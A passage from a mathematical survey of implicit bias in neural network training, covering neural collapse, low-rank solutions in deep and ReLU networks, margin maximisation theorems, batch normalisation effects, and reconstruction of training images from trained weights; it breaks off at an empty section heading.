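Softmax preserves this basis, as the case with one example per class and the classes numbered from 0 in binary shows. If the columns of $\Phi$ are the singular vectors of the logit matrix $Z$, the logit that an example of class $j$ gives to class $k$ depends only on which binary digits of $j$ and $k$ differ. Every column of $Z$ then contains the same $K$ numbers in a different order. Softmax exponentiates these numbers and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which is the same in every column, so the entries of the probability matrix $P$ also depend only on which digits differ. The label matrix $Y$ has this pattern too, and so does the error $Y-P$. Any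 matrix with this pattern has the columns of $\Phi$ as its singular vectors, so the gradient changes only the singular values of $W$ and $H$.

The all-ones column never changes, which leaves $K-1$ singular values $a_1,\dots,a_{K-1}$ of the logit matrix. If $W$ and $H$ start with matching singular values, rescaling $a$ and time by constants gives

$$\frac{da_i}{dt}=a_i\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\Psi_{ij}\,p_j,\qquad m_j=\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\Psi_{ij}\,a_i .$$

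Here $m_j$ is the lead over the $j$-th wrong class, and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to that class. An entry of $\Psi$ is 2 where the corresponding entry of $\Phi$ is −1, and 0 elsewhere. Each singular value separates the correct class from half of the $K$ classes, and its relative growth rate is twice the total probability the model still gives to those classes. A large singular value has already made their probabilities small, so it grows by a smaller factor than the others.

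With four classes, the leads are twice the pairwise sums of the singular values:

$$2(a_1+a_3),\qquad 2(a_2+a_3),\qquad 2(a_1+a_2).$$

When the singular values are $(3,1,1)$, the correct class leads the three wrong classes by 8, 4 and 8. The wrong class that trails by 4 gets $e^4\approx55$ times as much probability as either of the other wrong classes. Both small singular values help to separate this class from the correct one, but the large one does not. Relative to its size, each small value therefore grows $(e^4+1)/2\approx28$ times as fast as the large one. In absolute terms it grows about 9 times as fast, so the gap closes.

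### Why the flow ends in collapse

Garrod and colleagues prove that all the singular values become equal in proportion, for any positive starting values. They measure the distance from equality by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between equal shares and the actual shares $\hat a_i=a_i/\sum_j a_j$. This works out as the logarithm of the arithmetic mean of the singular values divided by their geometric mean:

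$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln\Big(\frac1{K-1}\sum_i a_i\Big)-\frac1{K-1}\sum_i\ln a_i .$$

It is zero when all the values are equal and 0.14 at $(3,1,1)$, and it grows without limit as any share approaches zero. Substituting the growth equation shows that its rate of change is a positive number times

$$\sum_j (m_j-\bar m)\,e^{-m_j},$$

where $\bar m$ is the average lead. The factor $e^{-m_j}$ is largest for leads below the average, so the negative terms outweigh the positive ones. The sum is zero only when all the leads are equal, and equal leads require equal singular values. The divergence therefore falls throughout training, and the shares converge to $1/(K-1)$.

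This was the first proof that gradient flow on multiclass cross-entropy reaches collapse without weight decay. It assumes equally frequent classes, free features, a power-of-two number of classes and initial weights in the Hadamard basis. Every singular value must also start above zero, because one that starts at zero stays at zero.

### Long delays near low-rank states

Convergence to collapse can take far longer than any real training run. Suppose the four-class model starts at $(1,1,0.001)$, close to the paired matrix, which has two equal singular values and a third equal to zero. Under the growth equation, once the leads are large, the third value grows approximately in proportion to the square of the other two. It reaches half their size only when they are about 550. By then every lead is above 1,600 and the loss is below $10^{-700}$, too small for an ordinary floating-point number to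 represent.

The delay comes from the factor $a_i$ in the growth equation, which exists because the logits are a product of two trained matrices. If we train the logits directly, the factor disappears. From the same start, the third value is then already 3.94 when the other two reach 4. Garrod and colleagues prove that direct training always reduces the squared distance from equality,

$$M=\tfrac12\sum_i\Big(\hat a_i-\tfrac1{K-1}\Big)^2 .$$

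In the two-matrix model, this distance always falls with four classes, but it can rise with eight or more. Garrod and colleagues started an eight-class run at $(1,1,1,1,0.001,0.001,0.001)$. After a very brief dip, $M$ rose for the rest of the run, while the KL divergence kept falling.

The leads explain why $M$ rises. With eight classes, each lead is twice the sum of four of the seven singular values. At this start, one lead depends only on the fourth value and the three tiny ones, so it is about 2, while the others are at least 4. Training therefore raises the fourth value more than the first three, and the singular values move towards the proportions $(1,1,1,2,0,0,0)$. This increases the smallest lead from 0.5 to 0.8 of the total of the singular values, but it also makes the shares less equal, so $M$ rises from about 0.054 towards 0.069. At collapse the smallest lead would be 1.14 times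 the total, but reaching collapse requires the three tiny values to become as large as the others. They do grow by larger factors than the others, which is why the KL divergence falls.

Training must eventually turn towards collapse, but it slows exponentially as the sum of the singular values grows, so the weights can stay near a low-rank state for an arbitrarily long time. Whether the weights appear to be approaching collapse also depends on how one measures the distance from it. The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value always falls with eight classes but can rise with sixteen.

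Small random initial weights usually avoid these delays. In a wide network they first produce logits with nearly equal singular values, as we saw, and the ratios between those values keep moving towards 1 while the logits are small. Garrod and colleagues also prove that $M$ cannot rise once it is small enough. But with eight classes and singular values around 1, their threshold requires shares within roughly half a percent of equality, and it gets stricter as the weights grow. The proof therefore does not guarantee that a typical random start continues towards equal singular values.

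Simulations suggest that training from small random weights does move the singular values towards equality. Garrod and colleagues trained a four-class model ten times from random weights of size about 0.001. For the first thousand steps the loss hardly changed, while the singular vectors turned towards the subspace that collapse requires. The singular values then grew sharply, the loss fell, and their shares drifted slowly towards one third each. Hadamard starts with the same initial singular values behaved similarly, although the two matched less closely with sixteen classes.

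### Unequal class sizes

If some classes are more frequent than others, the solution to the margin problem no longer has equal singular values. Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, solved the problem for training sets with two class sizes. The best logit matrix is still the centred label matrix, which gives each example's correct class the logit $1-1/K$ and every other class $-1/K$. The correct class therefore leads every other class by 1 on every example, however uneven the classes are.

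But each class's column appears in this matrix once for every example of that class, so frequent classes have more weight in its singular values. In the earlier example, where two classes were ten times as frequent as the other two, the singular values of the optimal logit matrix are proportional to $\sqrt{10}$, $\sqrt{5.5}$ and 1. Those of $W$ are proportional to the square roots of these numbers, about 1.78, 1.53 and 1, so its stable rank is 2.06 instead of 3.

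The imbalance changes the geometry because the norm counts the features of every example. A long feature vector shared by all examples of a frequent class adds ten times as much to the norm as one shared by all examples of a rare class. At the optimum, frequent classes therefore have shorter features, with longer weight vectors to compensate. In this example, the formulas of Thrampoulidis and colleagues give weight vectors that are 1.41 times as long for frequent classes as for rare ones, and feature vectors that are 1.51 times as long for rare classes as for frequent ones.

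The angles between weight vectors also change. They are 117° between two frequent classes and 85° between two rare ones, compared with 109.5° for all pairs at collapse. The angle between rare classes falls slowly to zero as the imbalance grows without limit.

The averaging argument fails here because swapping a frequent class with a rare one changes the problem. Thrampoulidis and colleagues instead solve the dual problem explicitly and show that it has a single solution. They prove which weights are optimal but only conjecture that gradient descent reaches them.

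Weight decay also matters more with unequal classes. When the classes are equal, the optimum has the shape of collapse at every positive strength of weight decay. When there are more than two classes and they are unequal, the optimum approaches the margin-maximising shape only as the strength tends to zero, and no positive strength gives that shape exactly.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues tested the predictions by training two standard image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-13, on three ten-class datasets. Each training set had 25,250 images, and the frequent classes were 1, 5, 10 or 100 times as large as the rare ones. When the class sizes were unequal, the weights and features came closer to the predicted geometry than to collapse, and they kept approaching it over 350 passes through the data. Convergence was slowest at a ratio of 100, and the features matched the prediction less closely than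 the weights did.

These networks used weight decay, which gives the loss a finite minimum. The experiments therefore support the predicted geometry, but they don't test whether gradient descent would reach it without weight decay.

Language models differ even more from the balanced case, because their features usually have far fewer dimensions than there are tokens. The logit matrix cannot have more non-zero singular values than the features have dimensions, so it cannot have $K-1$ equal ones.

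### Several trained layers above the features

The margin argument changes again if more than one weight matrix acts on the free features. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, study a product $Z=W_L\cdots W_1H$ with cross-entropy and weight decay on every factor. Counting $H$, there are $m=L+1$ matrices. The smallest total squared norm that gives a product with singular values $s_i$ is

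$$m\sum_i s_i^{2/m}.$$

With two matrices ($m = 2$), the sum of $s_i^{2/m}$ is the nuclear norm. As $m$ grows, $s_i^{2/m}$ approaches 1 for every non-zero singular value, so the sum approaches the rank. Increasing a singular value that is already non-zero then adds little to the sum, while making a zero singular value non-zero still adds about 1.

The table gives the sum $\sum_i s_i^{2/m}$ for three ways of separating ten classes with one example each, all scaled so that the smallest lead is 1. Collapse has nine singular values of 1. Grouping the classes into five pairs, as in the four-class matrix above, gives five singular values of 2. The third option spaces ten unit vectors evenly around a circle and uses their scaled inner products as the logits. The logit matrix then has rank two, but neighbouring vectors are so close that both singular values must be 26.2 to reach a lead of 1.

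| Matrices in the product | Collapse | Five pairs | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 52.4 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 9 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 5.9 |

Collapse has the smallest weight decay penalty only with two matrices. The paired solution has a larger lead within each pair and the same lead everywhere else, so it also fits the labels better at the same scale. Collapse therefore cannot be the global minimum of the loss with weight decay. Garrod and Keating prove this for at least six classes when $L=2$ and at least four when $L\ge3$. They also show that, if weight decay is weak enough, at most two singular values of the optimal logit matrix keep a significant share as layers are added. The shares of all the others shrink at least exponentially with the number of layers.

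The same comparison applies to the margin problem without weight decay. In a deep model, collapse still meets the KKT conditions, but it no longer has the largest normalised margin. Proving that gradient flow reaches some KKT point therefore narrows down the singular values even less in a deep model than in the two-matrix one.

### Low-rank solutions with ReLU layers

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, found the same problem in networks with ReLU layers, although their proof is for squared loss. They show that solutions of lower rank achieve a lower loss than collapsed ones when there are at least ten classes and three layers above the features, or at least six classes and four layers.

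In their solution for ten classes, the features in the middle layers have only five directions, so these layers have rank 5 instead of 10. Five directions form ten pairs, and each class activates a different pair. The last hidden layer has one unit for each pair, with weight −1 on that pair's two directions and +1 on the other three. Up to scale, the unit's input is −2 for its own class, 0 for classes that share one direction with it, and 2 for the three classes that share none.

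ReLU changes the −2 to 0, which raises the rank of the features from 5 to 10, so the final layer can separate all ten classes. The middle layers need a much smaller weight norm because their rank is low, and the ReLU restores the missing directions just before the final layer.

Gradient descent finds solutions of this kind. Súkeník and colleagues ran it ten times on a four-layer model with free features and ten classes, and the class means in the intermediate layers ended with ranks of 5 to 8. The loss was below the lowest that collapse can achieve, and a few runs found exactly the arrangement of pairs.

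The effect also appeared in full image classifiers with ordinary weight decay on all layers. Súkeník and colleagues attached five fully connected layers to a ResNet20 network. In the third of these layers, the matrix of class means had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and between 5 and 7 on MNIST's handwritten digits. Collapse would give rank 10 on both. The features of each class still gathered at their mean, so only the equal spacing of the classes failed. These runs used strong weight decay, and on CIFAR-10 weaker decay did not bring the rank below 10.

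With weaker weight decay or wider layers, training often reached collapse even though a better solution existed. Therefore, in the free-features experiments, wider networks sometimes ended with a higher loss than narrow ones. In Garrod and Keating's two-layer linear model with ten classes, one run ended in collapse and another in the five-pair solution.

They offer two reasons why collapse persists. First, when weight decay is weak, some collapsed solutions are critical points where no small change lowers the loss to second order, so gradient descent can settle there. Second, as the layers get wider, the set of collapsed solutions gains dimensions faster than the set of low-rank ones, which plausibly makes collapsed solutions easier to find. The second reason is heuristic, because training does not necessarily reach a larger set of solutions more often.

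The answer also depends on the architecture. According to *CÆNL* (2026), Súkeník and colleagues later proved that the global optima of certain ResNets and transformers with weight decay are close to collapse, and get closer as depth increases. These networks have skip connections, so they are not plain products of weight matrices, and the low-rank calculation above does not apply to them directly.

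## Do nonlinear networks also maximise a margin?

Once a nonlinear network classifies its training data correctly, further training increases a normalised margin but does not always reach the largest one. Lyu and Li prove the increase for homogeneous networks, and newer work extends it to many networks with skip connections. But even a ReLU network with two hidden neurons can end up at weights where a small change would increase the normalised margin.

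### Why the margin rises

The normalised margin can fall for short periods during training. It depends only on the worst example, whereas gradient descent lowers the total loss over all of them. Lyu and Li therefore replace the smallest lead with a smooth approximation. For two classes and the exponential loss, let $q_i$ be the lead on example $i$, so that the loss is $\mathcal L=\sum_i e^{-q_i}$. The smoothed margin of a network of order $L$ is

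$$\tilde\gamma=\frac{\log(1/\mathcal L)}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

With $n$ examples, $\log(1/\mathcal L)$ lies between $q_{\min}-\log n$ and $q_{\min}$. For 50,000 examples, $\log n$ is 10.8. The smoothed and exact margins can therefore differ a lot when the smallest lead, $q_{\min}$, is 15, but by about 1% at most when it is 1,000.

The theorem is that, once $\mathcal L$ is below 1, gradient flow never lowers the smoothed margin and strictly raises it whenever the weights change direction. The proof rests on an identity due to Euler. Differentiating the homogeneity relation $q_i(c\,\theta)=c^L q_i(\theta)$ with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives

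$$\langle\theta,\nabla q_i\rangle=L\,q_i .$$

Let $\rho=\|\theta\|$, and split the velocity of the weights into a part along $\theta$, with speed $r=d\rho/dt$, and a sideways part with speed $s$. Gradient flow moves the weights at velocity $\sum_i e^{-q_i}\nabla q_i$, so Euler's identity gives

$$\rho\,r=L\sum_i e^{-q_i}q_i\;\ge\;L\,\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L).$$

The inequality holds because every lead is at least $\log(1/\mathcal L)$. The right-hand side is positive when $\mathcal L<1$, so the norm grows. The loss falls at the rate $r^2+s^2$, the squared speed of the weights. Combining these facts gives

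$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma=\frac{r^2+s^2}{\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)}-\frac{Lr}{\rho}\;\ge\;\frac{L\,s^2}{\rho\,r}\;\ge\;0.$$

The term $Lr/\rho$ accounts for the growth of the norm, which the smoothed margin divides out. The remainder comes from the sideways movement and is never negative.

The same inequality leads to the KKT conditions. If we measure time by $\log\rho$ instead of $t$, it states that $\log\tilde\gamma$ rises at a rate of at least $L(s/r)^2$. The smoothed margin has an upper bound, but $\log\rho$ grows forever, so at some late times $s/r$ must be arbitrarily small. The weights are then almost parallel to their own velocity:

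$$\theta\;\approx\;\text{a positive multiple of}\;\sum_i e^{-q_i}\nabla q_i .$$

This is the KKT equation with multipliers proportional to $e^{-q_i}$. An example whose normalised lead stays above the minimum gets a multiplier that vanishes relative to the others as the norm grows. Lyu and Li then show that every limit of the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$ is also a limit of such nearly parallel states, so it is the direction of a KKT point.

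For cross-entropy with any number of classes, $-\log(e^{\mathcal L}-1)$ replaces $\log(1/\mathcal L)$. It is positive exactly when the loss is below $\log 2$, and the conclusions are the same.

The proof also shows that the loss falls like $1/\big(t\,(\log t)^{2-2/L}\big)$ and the norm grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$. With $L=1$ these are the rates for a linear classifier. The leads grow like $\log t$ at every depth, but the weights of deeper networks grow more slowly. A three-layer network takes about $10^{24}$ steps to double the norm it reached after a thousand steps.

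### From limit points to a single direction

Lyu and Li's inequality limits the sum of the squared turns, but the weights could still turn forever. For example, turns of $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13,\dots$ radians add up to infinity, even though their squares have a finite sum.

Ji and Telgarsky prove that the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$ converges by showing that its path has finite length. They use results from o-minimal geometry, which studies classes of functions that cannot oscillate infinitely often. The usual layers and losses belong to such a class, but the function that Lyu and Li built to make the direction circle forever does not. Because the direction converges, the normalised lead of every training example also converges, not only the smallest one.

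Ji and Telgarsky's second theorem, on the alignment of weights and gradient, does not follow from the KKT conditions. The smoothed margin approaches the smallest lead of any example, and this minimum has kinks where several examples tie. The gradient could therefore keep shifting between tied examples even after the weights had settled. Ji and Telgarsky rule this out for networks whose gradients have no jumps. This includes networks with squared ReLU activations but not ordinary ReLU networks, whose gradients jump when a unit switches on.

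They also tracked the normalised leads of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in two convolutional networks, a version of AlexNet without biases and an unmodified DenseNet. The leads settled in both, although the theorem does not cover DenseNet, which has biases and skip connections.

### Skip connections and other activations

Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, explain why the theory can survive such departures from homogeneity. They call a network $f$ near-homogeneous of order $M$ if Euler's identity holds up to an error of lower order:

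$$\big|\langle\theta,\nabla f\rangle-M f\big|\;\le\;p'(\|\theta\|),$$

where $p$ is a polynomial of degree at most $M$ with non-negative coefficients, so the error grows no faster than $\|\theta\|^{M-1}$. They also require that the output and its gradient grow no faster than they would in a homogeneous network.

A small example is $f=a\,\sigma(w^\top x)+w^\top x$, where $\sigma$ is the ReLU function. The first term has order 2, and the second, a skip connection, has order 1. The error in Euler's identity with $M=2$ is $|w^\top x|$, which is at most $\|\theta\|$ for inputs of length at most 1.

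As the weights grow, only the terms of the highest order matter. Cai and colleagues define the homogenised network as

$$f_{\mathsf H}(\theta;x)=\lim_{c\to\infty}\frac{f(c\,\theta;x)}{c^M}.$$

In the example it is $a\,\sigma(w^\top x)$, without the skip connection. The biases of later layers disappear in the same way. GELU, a smooth activation common in language models, becomes ReLU.

The other condition, strong separability, requires the loss to become small enough that removing these lower-order terms would not change any prediction. From $p$, Cai and colleagues construct a function $p_a$ of degree at most $M-1$ that bounds the difference between $f$ and $f_{\mathsf H}$. At some point in training, the total exponential loss must be below $e^{-p_a(\|\theta\|)}$. Every lead then exceeds $p_a(\|\theta\|)$, so the homogenised network also classifies every example correctly. In the small example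 $p_a(\|\theta\|)=\|\theta\|$, so at a norm of 10 the total loss must be below 0.000045. For a homogeneous network $p_a$ is zero, so the condition is the earlier requirement that the total loss be below 1.

Under these conditions, gradient flow steadily increases a modified margin,

$$\frac{\log(1/\mathcal L)-p_a(\|\theta\|)}{\|\theta\|^M},$$

where $\mathcal L$ is still the total loss. The direction of the weights converges, and the loss and the norm follow the same rates as before, with $M$ in place of $L$. The results extend to gradient descent with any fixed step size if the network is smooth enough and the loss first falls below a threshold that shrinks as the step size grows.

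The limiting direction is a KKT point of the margin problem for the homogenised network, under the further assumption that the original network is continuously differentiable and its gradient approaches that of the homogenised network. This implies that the homogenised network is continuously differentiable too. The homogenised version of an ordinary GELU network is a ReLU network, which is not continuously differentiable, so the KKT result excludes ordinary GELU networks, even though the results on the margin and the direction include them.

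Strong separability is harder to guarantee than near-homogeneity. If some weights let the homogenised network separate the data, scaling them up satisfies the condition, but training might never reach such weights. Cai and colleagues prove that training does reach them for one two-layer network with skip connections, provided the weights start at zero, the data is linearly separable, and every example has a mirror image with the opposite label.

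At these rates, training can also take a very long time to approach the limit. A ResNet-18 without batch normalisation is near-homogeneous of order 18, so its norm grows like $(\log t)^{1/18}$, and doubling the norm requires multiplying $\log t$ by $2^{18} = 262{,}144$.

These theorems assume two classes and the exponential loss, so they don't cover multiclass cross-entropy. Alignment with the gradient is also left for future work. Normalisation layers and softmax attention don't meet the definition of near-homogeneity, because their outputs stay bounded however large the weights become. That excludes standard transformers and ResNets.

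### What batch normalisation changes

Batch normalisation divides each unit's input by its standard deviation across a batch of examples, after subtracting the mean. Scaling up the weights $w$ that feed into this step therefore has no effect on the output, which makes the network homogeneous of order 0 in $w$. Euler's identity then gives

$$\langle w,\nabla_w f\rangle=0 .$$

The gradient is perpendicular to $w$, so gradient flow can turn $w$ but not change its length. Only weights after the last normalisation step can make the logits grow. The direction of the full weight vector $\theta$ then converges to one in which the entries for $w$ are zero, so this limit contains no information about where $w$ points.

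The KKT equation also fails, because it would make $w$ a combination of gradients that are all perpendicular to $w$, which is impossible unless $w=0$.

A small example shows how the classifier can change. Take a linear classifier and two examples whose label-multiplied inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$. Without normalisation, the maximum-margin direction is $(1,0)$, which gives the second example twice the lead of the first. Now let the leads be

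$$a\,\frac{w^\top x_i}{R(w)},\qquad R(w)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\big((w^\top x_1)^2+(w^\top x_2)^2\big)},$$

with a trained gain $a$. This is batch normalisation over the whole dataset, without the subtraction of the mean.

The squares of the two leads, before multiplication by $a$, always average 1, so the smaller lead is largest when the two are equal, at $w\propto(1,-1)$. If $a$ is positive and both examples start correctly classified, gradient flow on the exponential loss turns $w$ to this direction, 45 degrees from the usual one. With normalisation, gradient flow favours equal leads instead of a short $w$. The new classifier's smaller lead, relative to the length of $w$, is only 0.71 times the maximum.

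### When the limit is not a local optimum

We saw that gradient flow reaches the global optimum of the margin problem in fully connected linear networks. Vardi and colleagues ask what the KKT theorem guarantees for other architectures. In the table, "global" and "local" mean that the limit of gradient flow is always a global or local optimum, respectively, and "none" means that it may not even be a local optimum. All results are for two classes.

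| Network | Condition on the limit | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any depth | none | global | none |
| Two layers, some weights may be missing | none | none | none |
| Two layers, some weights may be missing | every hidden unit has non-zero incoming weights | global | none |
| Two layers, some weights may be missing | every hidden unit gets a non-zero input on every example | global | local |
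| Two layers, weights may be shared | every hidden unit gets a non-zero input on every example | none | none |
| Three or more layers, some weights may be missing | every hidden unit gets a non-zero input on every example | none | none |

Non-zero inputs help two-layer ReLU networks because they keep every unit away from its kink, so a small change in the weights doesn't switch any unit on or off. Near the limit, the network therefore behaves like a linear one. For two-layer linear networks without shared weights, Vardi and colleagues make the margin problem convex by combining each unit's incoming and outgoing weights into a single vector.

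With three layers this no longer works, even without ReLU. In a diagonal linear network with input $(1,1)$ and equal starting weights, both chains of weights grow equally by symmetry. At the limit, each chain contributes half the margin, and the squared norm is 3.78 when the weights are scaled to a margin of 1. Using one chain alone would give the same margin with a squared norm of 3, and shifting even a little of the margin from one chain to the other lowers the norm.

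### A two-neuron example

The simplest failure in a fully connected ReLU network needs two neurons and two examples. The network computes

$$v_1\,\sigma(w_1^\top x)+v_2\,\sigma(w_2^\top x),$$

and the examples are $x_1=(1,\tfrac14)$ and $x_2=(-1,\tfrac14)$, both with label $+1$. Suppose that the first neuron starts active on both examples, with $v_1>0$, and the second starts active on neither.

The second neuron outputs zero on both examples, so it gets no gradient and only the first neuron can learn to fit them. The examples' horizontal coordinates have opposite signs, so turning $w_1$ towards one example reduces the lead on the other, whose gradient then grows and turns $w_1$ back. Only increasing the vertical coordinate of $w_1$ helps both examples. $w_1$ therefore grows without limit and tends to point straight up, while the second neuron stays at its starting size and its share of the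 weights tends to zero.

Scaled to give both examples a lead of 1, the limit is

$$w_1=(0,2),\quad v_1=2,\quad w_2=(0,0),\quad v_2=0,$$

with a squared norm of 8. This is a KKT point, but we can improve it by making slight use of the second neuron. Tilt the first neuron to $w_1=(-0.01,\,1.96)$ and set $w_2=(0.2,\,0)$ and $v_2=0.2$. On $x_1$ the two neurons contribute 0.96 and 0.04. On $x_2$ the first contributes 1 and the second is inactive. Both leads are still 1, but the squared norm is now 7.92, and even smaller changes of this kind also reduce it.

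The best solution gives each example its own neuron and has a squared norm of 3.88. Vardi and colleagues note that the gap can be arbitrarily large. If we replace $\tfrac14$ with 0.01, the two examples point in almost opposite directions. Fitting both with one neuron then requires a squared norm of 200, compared with about 4 for two neurons.

Ordinary random initialization can produce this starting condition, but rarely does. If each neuron starts in a uniformly random direction, the probability is about 0.6%, counting both ways of assigning the roles. In a wider network, this particular failure would require all the other neurons to start inactive on both examples. The example therefore shows a limit of the KKT theorem's guarantee, not the usual outcome of training.

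### In what sense the limit is optimal

Lyu and Li prove that the limit is still the best solution to a narrower problem, in which the features are fixed. Each training example's feature vector is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, evaluated at the limiting weights. The limiting weights point in the maximum-margin direction for a linear classifier on these features, though other weights would produce other features. (For ReLU networks, the result requires a suitable choice of gradients at the kinks.) In the two-neuron example, the second neuron's features are all zero at the limit, so the linear classifier cannot use that neuron.

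A global guarantee is possible if the network starts with enough different features. Ji and Telgarsky give one for a two-layer network with squared ReLU activations and fixed output signs, with inputs of length at most 1. Suppose that at some time during training, every direction in input space is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a neuron with a positive output sign and of another with a negative one, and every neuron's direction is within $\varepsilon$ of its limit. Then the limiting margin is at most $4\varepsilon$ below the best that an infinitely wide network could achieve.

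The guarantee requires more neurons than real networks can have, because the number needed to cover all directions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. It also assumes that the neurons barely change direction after that time, which limits how much more the network can learn about its features.

### Recovering training images from the weights

The KKT equation expresses the weights as a sum over training examples. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, tried to solve it backwards, looking for examples that would produce the known weights. For a network with output $\Phi$ and labels $y_i=\pm1$, they minimise

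$$\Big\|\theta-\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i)\Big\|^2$$

over the unknown inputs $x_i$ and multipliers $\lambda_i$, with penalties for negative multipliers and for pixel values outside the valid range.

Each weight gives one equation. The CIFAR-10 networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and about 4.1 million weights, while the 500 training images contained about 1.5 million numbers, so the weights could in principle determine the images.

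Haim and colleagues trained networks to distinguish animals from vehicles, or odd from even handwritten digits, for a million passes over 500 images. Starting from random noise, the method recovered dozens of training images, slightly noisy but clearly recognisable. The images it reconstructed well were on the margin, as the theory predicts, since all other examples have a multiplier of zero. The method also worked on a network with biases in every hidden layer, which is not homogeneous.

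This is good evidence that a finite training run can come close enough to satisfying the KKT equation for it to be useful. But the conditions were favourable. The first layer started from very small weights, which improved the results, and larger training sets made reconstruction harder. The researchers also picked out the successful reconstructions by comparing them with the training images, which an attacker would not have.

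Later papers extended reconstruction to multiclass networks. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) uses the KKT conditions for cross-entropy, and *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) also considers weight decay and other losses. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), these reconstruction attacks still work only on datasets of up to a few thousand examples and mostly on simple fully connected networks. *ImpMIA* uses the KKT conditions for the easier task of identifying which images in a candidate pool were in the training set.

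*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) shows that many different datasets satisfy the same KKT equation, so having more equations than unknowns does not make the solution unique. In a two-layer ReLU network, the gradient for an example is linear in the input as long as no hidden unit switches on or off. We can therefore replace an example $x$ with multiplier $\lambda$ by two examples, $x+\nu$ and $x-\nu$, each with multiplier $\lambda/2$, without changing the sum in the KKT equation. We can also merge two examples with the same label and the same active units into their weighted average.

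If the training data do not span the whole input space, $\nu$ can be perpendicular to all of them. At a KKT point, each hidden unit's weights are a combination of training examples, so moving along $\nu$ does not change any unit's input. The false examples can then be arbitrarily far from the real ones and still lie exactly on the margin.

In practice, an attacker who knows the data's range can rule out many of these false solutions. Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 random points on a sphere, then ran the attack from starting points on spheres of different radii. The attack's objective ended between 330 and 332 in every run, but the reconstructions got worse as the starting radius moved away from the true one. On CIFAR-10, they shifted every pixel by a constant that the attacker did not know. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions kept only vague traces of a few images, and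 with a shift of 5 the attack failed entirely.

Haim and colleagues found that training longer improved the reconstructions, but Refael and colleagues prove that false solutions can lie farther from the data as the network approaches a KKT point, and conclude that well-trained networks leak less. These findings can both be true, because Haim and colleagues' attack used the range of the pixels and Refael and colleagues' theory assumes no such knowledge. Refael and colleagues' experiments varied that knowledge rather than the length of training, so they do not establish that longer training protects against a well-informed attacker.

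### Does a larger margin mean better predictions?

To test their theorem, Lyu and Li trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST's handwritten digits and continued long after it reached perfect training accuracy. They raised the learning rate as the loss fell, to compensate for the shrinking gradients. The table gives results for the network with no biases after its first layer. The normalised margin is the smallest lead divided by the product of the layers' norms.

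| Passes through the data | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 107 | $10^{-20}$ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The margin grew about 21-fold, as the theory predicts, but test accuracy fell slightly. With a constant learning rate, the margin kept growing but reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes. On CIFAR-10, the margin of a larger convolutional network grew too, and its test accuracy again changed little. Networks with biases in every layer behaved similarly.

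These results cast doubt on the idea that margin growth explains why neural networks generalise. Many theoretical upper bounds on test error fall as the normalised margin grows, but a bound can fall a long way without the error changing. Lyu and Li don't explain the gap, but they point to a different quantity, Wei and Ma's all-layer margin, for which experiments did find that a larger margin improves generalisation.

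The margin was a better guide to robustness, which is how much an image must change before the network misclassifies it. Lyu and Li found that robustness improved on both training and test images between pass 38 and pass 10,000. Most of the gain came before pass 935, even though the margin more than doubled after that. They suggest that the network's sensitivity to its input, which also affects robustness, changed during training.

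The maximum-margin classifier can still predict poorly, because it can rely on a shortcut, as it did in Puli and colleagues' linear problem.

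## Do the weight matrices of nonlinear networks become low rank?

The weight matrices of nonlinear networks do not generally become low rank. Gradient flow drives every layer of a deep linear network with one output to rank one, but in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, a weight matrix can keep growing at the same rate in two directions forever. Proofs of low rank cover special cases: linear layers at the end of a network, very deep networks that reach the largest margin, and simple attention models. In larger networks, the singular values usually become more unequal during training, partly because of weight decay, but neighbouring layers align only weakly.

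### What ReLU does to the conservation law

The rank-one proof for linear networks requires every entry of $W_1W_1^\top-W_2^\top W_2$ to stay constant under gradient flow. With ReLU units between the two layers, only the diagonal entries, one for each hidden neuron, are guaranteed to stay constant. These stay constant because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the network's function unchanged, so the gradient has no component along this rescaling.

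The off-diagonal entries each compare two neurons, $u$ and $v$. Write $w_u$ for the incoming weights of neuron $u$ and $a_u$ for its outgoing weights. Let $s_u(i)$ be 1 if the neuron is active on example $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\delta_i$ be minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs on that example. Gradient flow then gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(w_u^\top w_v-a_u^\top a_v\big)=\sum_i\big(s_u(i)-s_v(i)\big)\Big[(a_u^\top\delta_i)(w_v^\top x_i)-(a_v^\top\delta_i)(w_u^\top x_i)\Big].$$

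An example contributes to this sum only if exactly one of the two neurons is active on it. The matrix relation therefore still holds within any group of neurons that are always active on the same examples. *Training Invariances and the Low-Rank Phenomenon* (Le and Jegelka, 2022) proves this for a wide class of networks, including ones with convolutional layers and some residual blocks, as long as no weight changes sign. It also shows that the relation does not hold in general for ReLU layers.

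### Two neurons that stay at rank two

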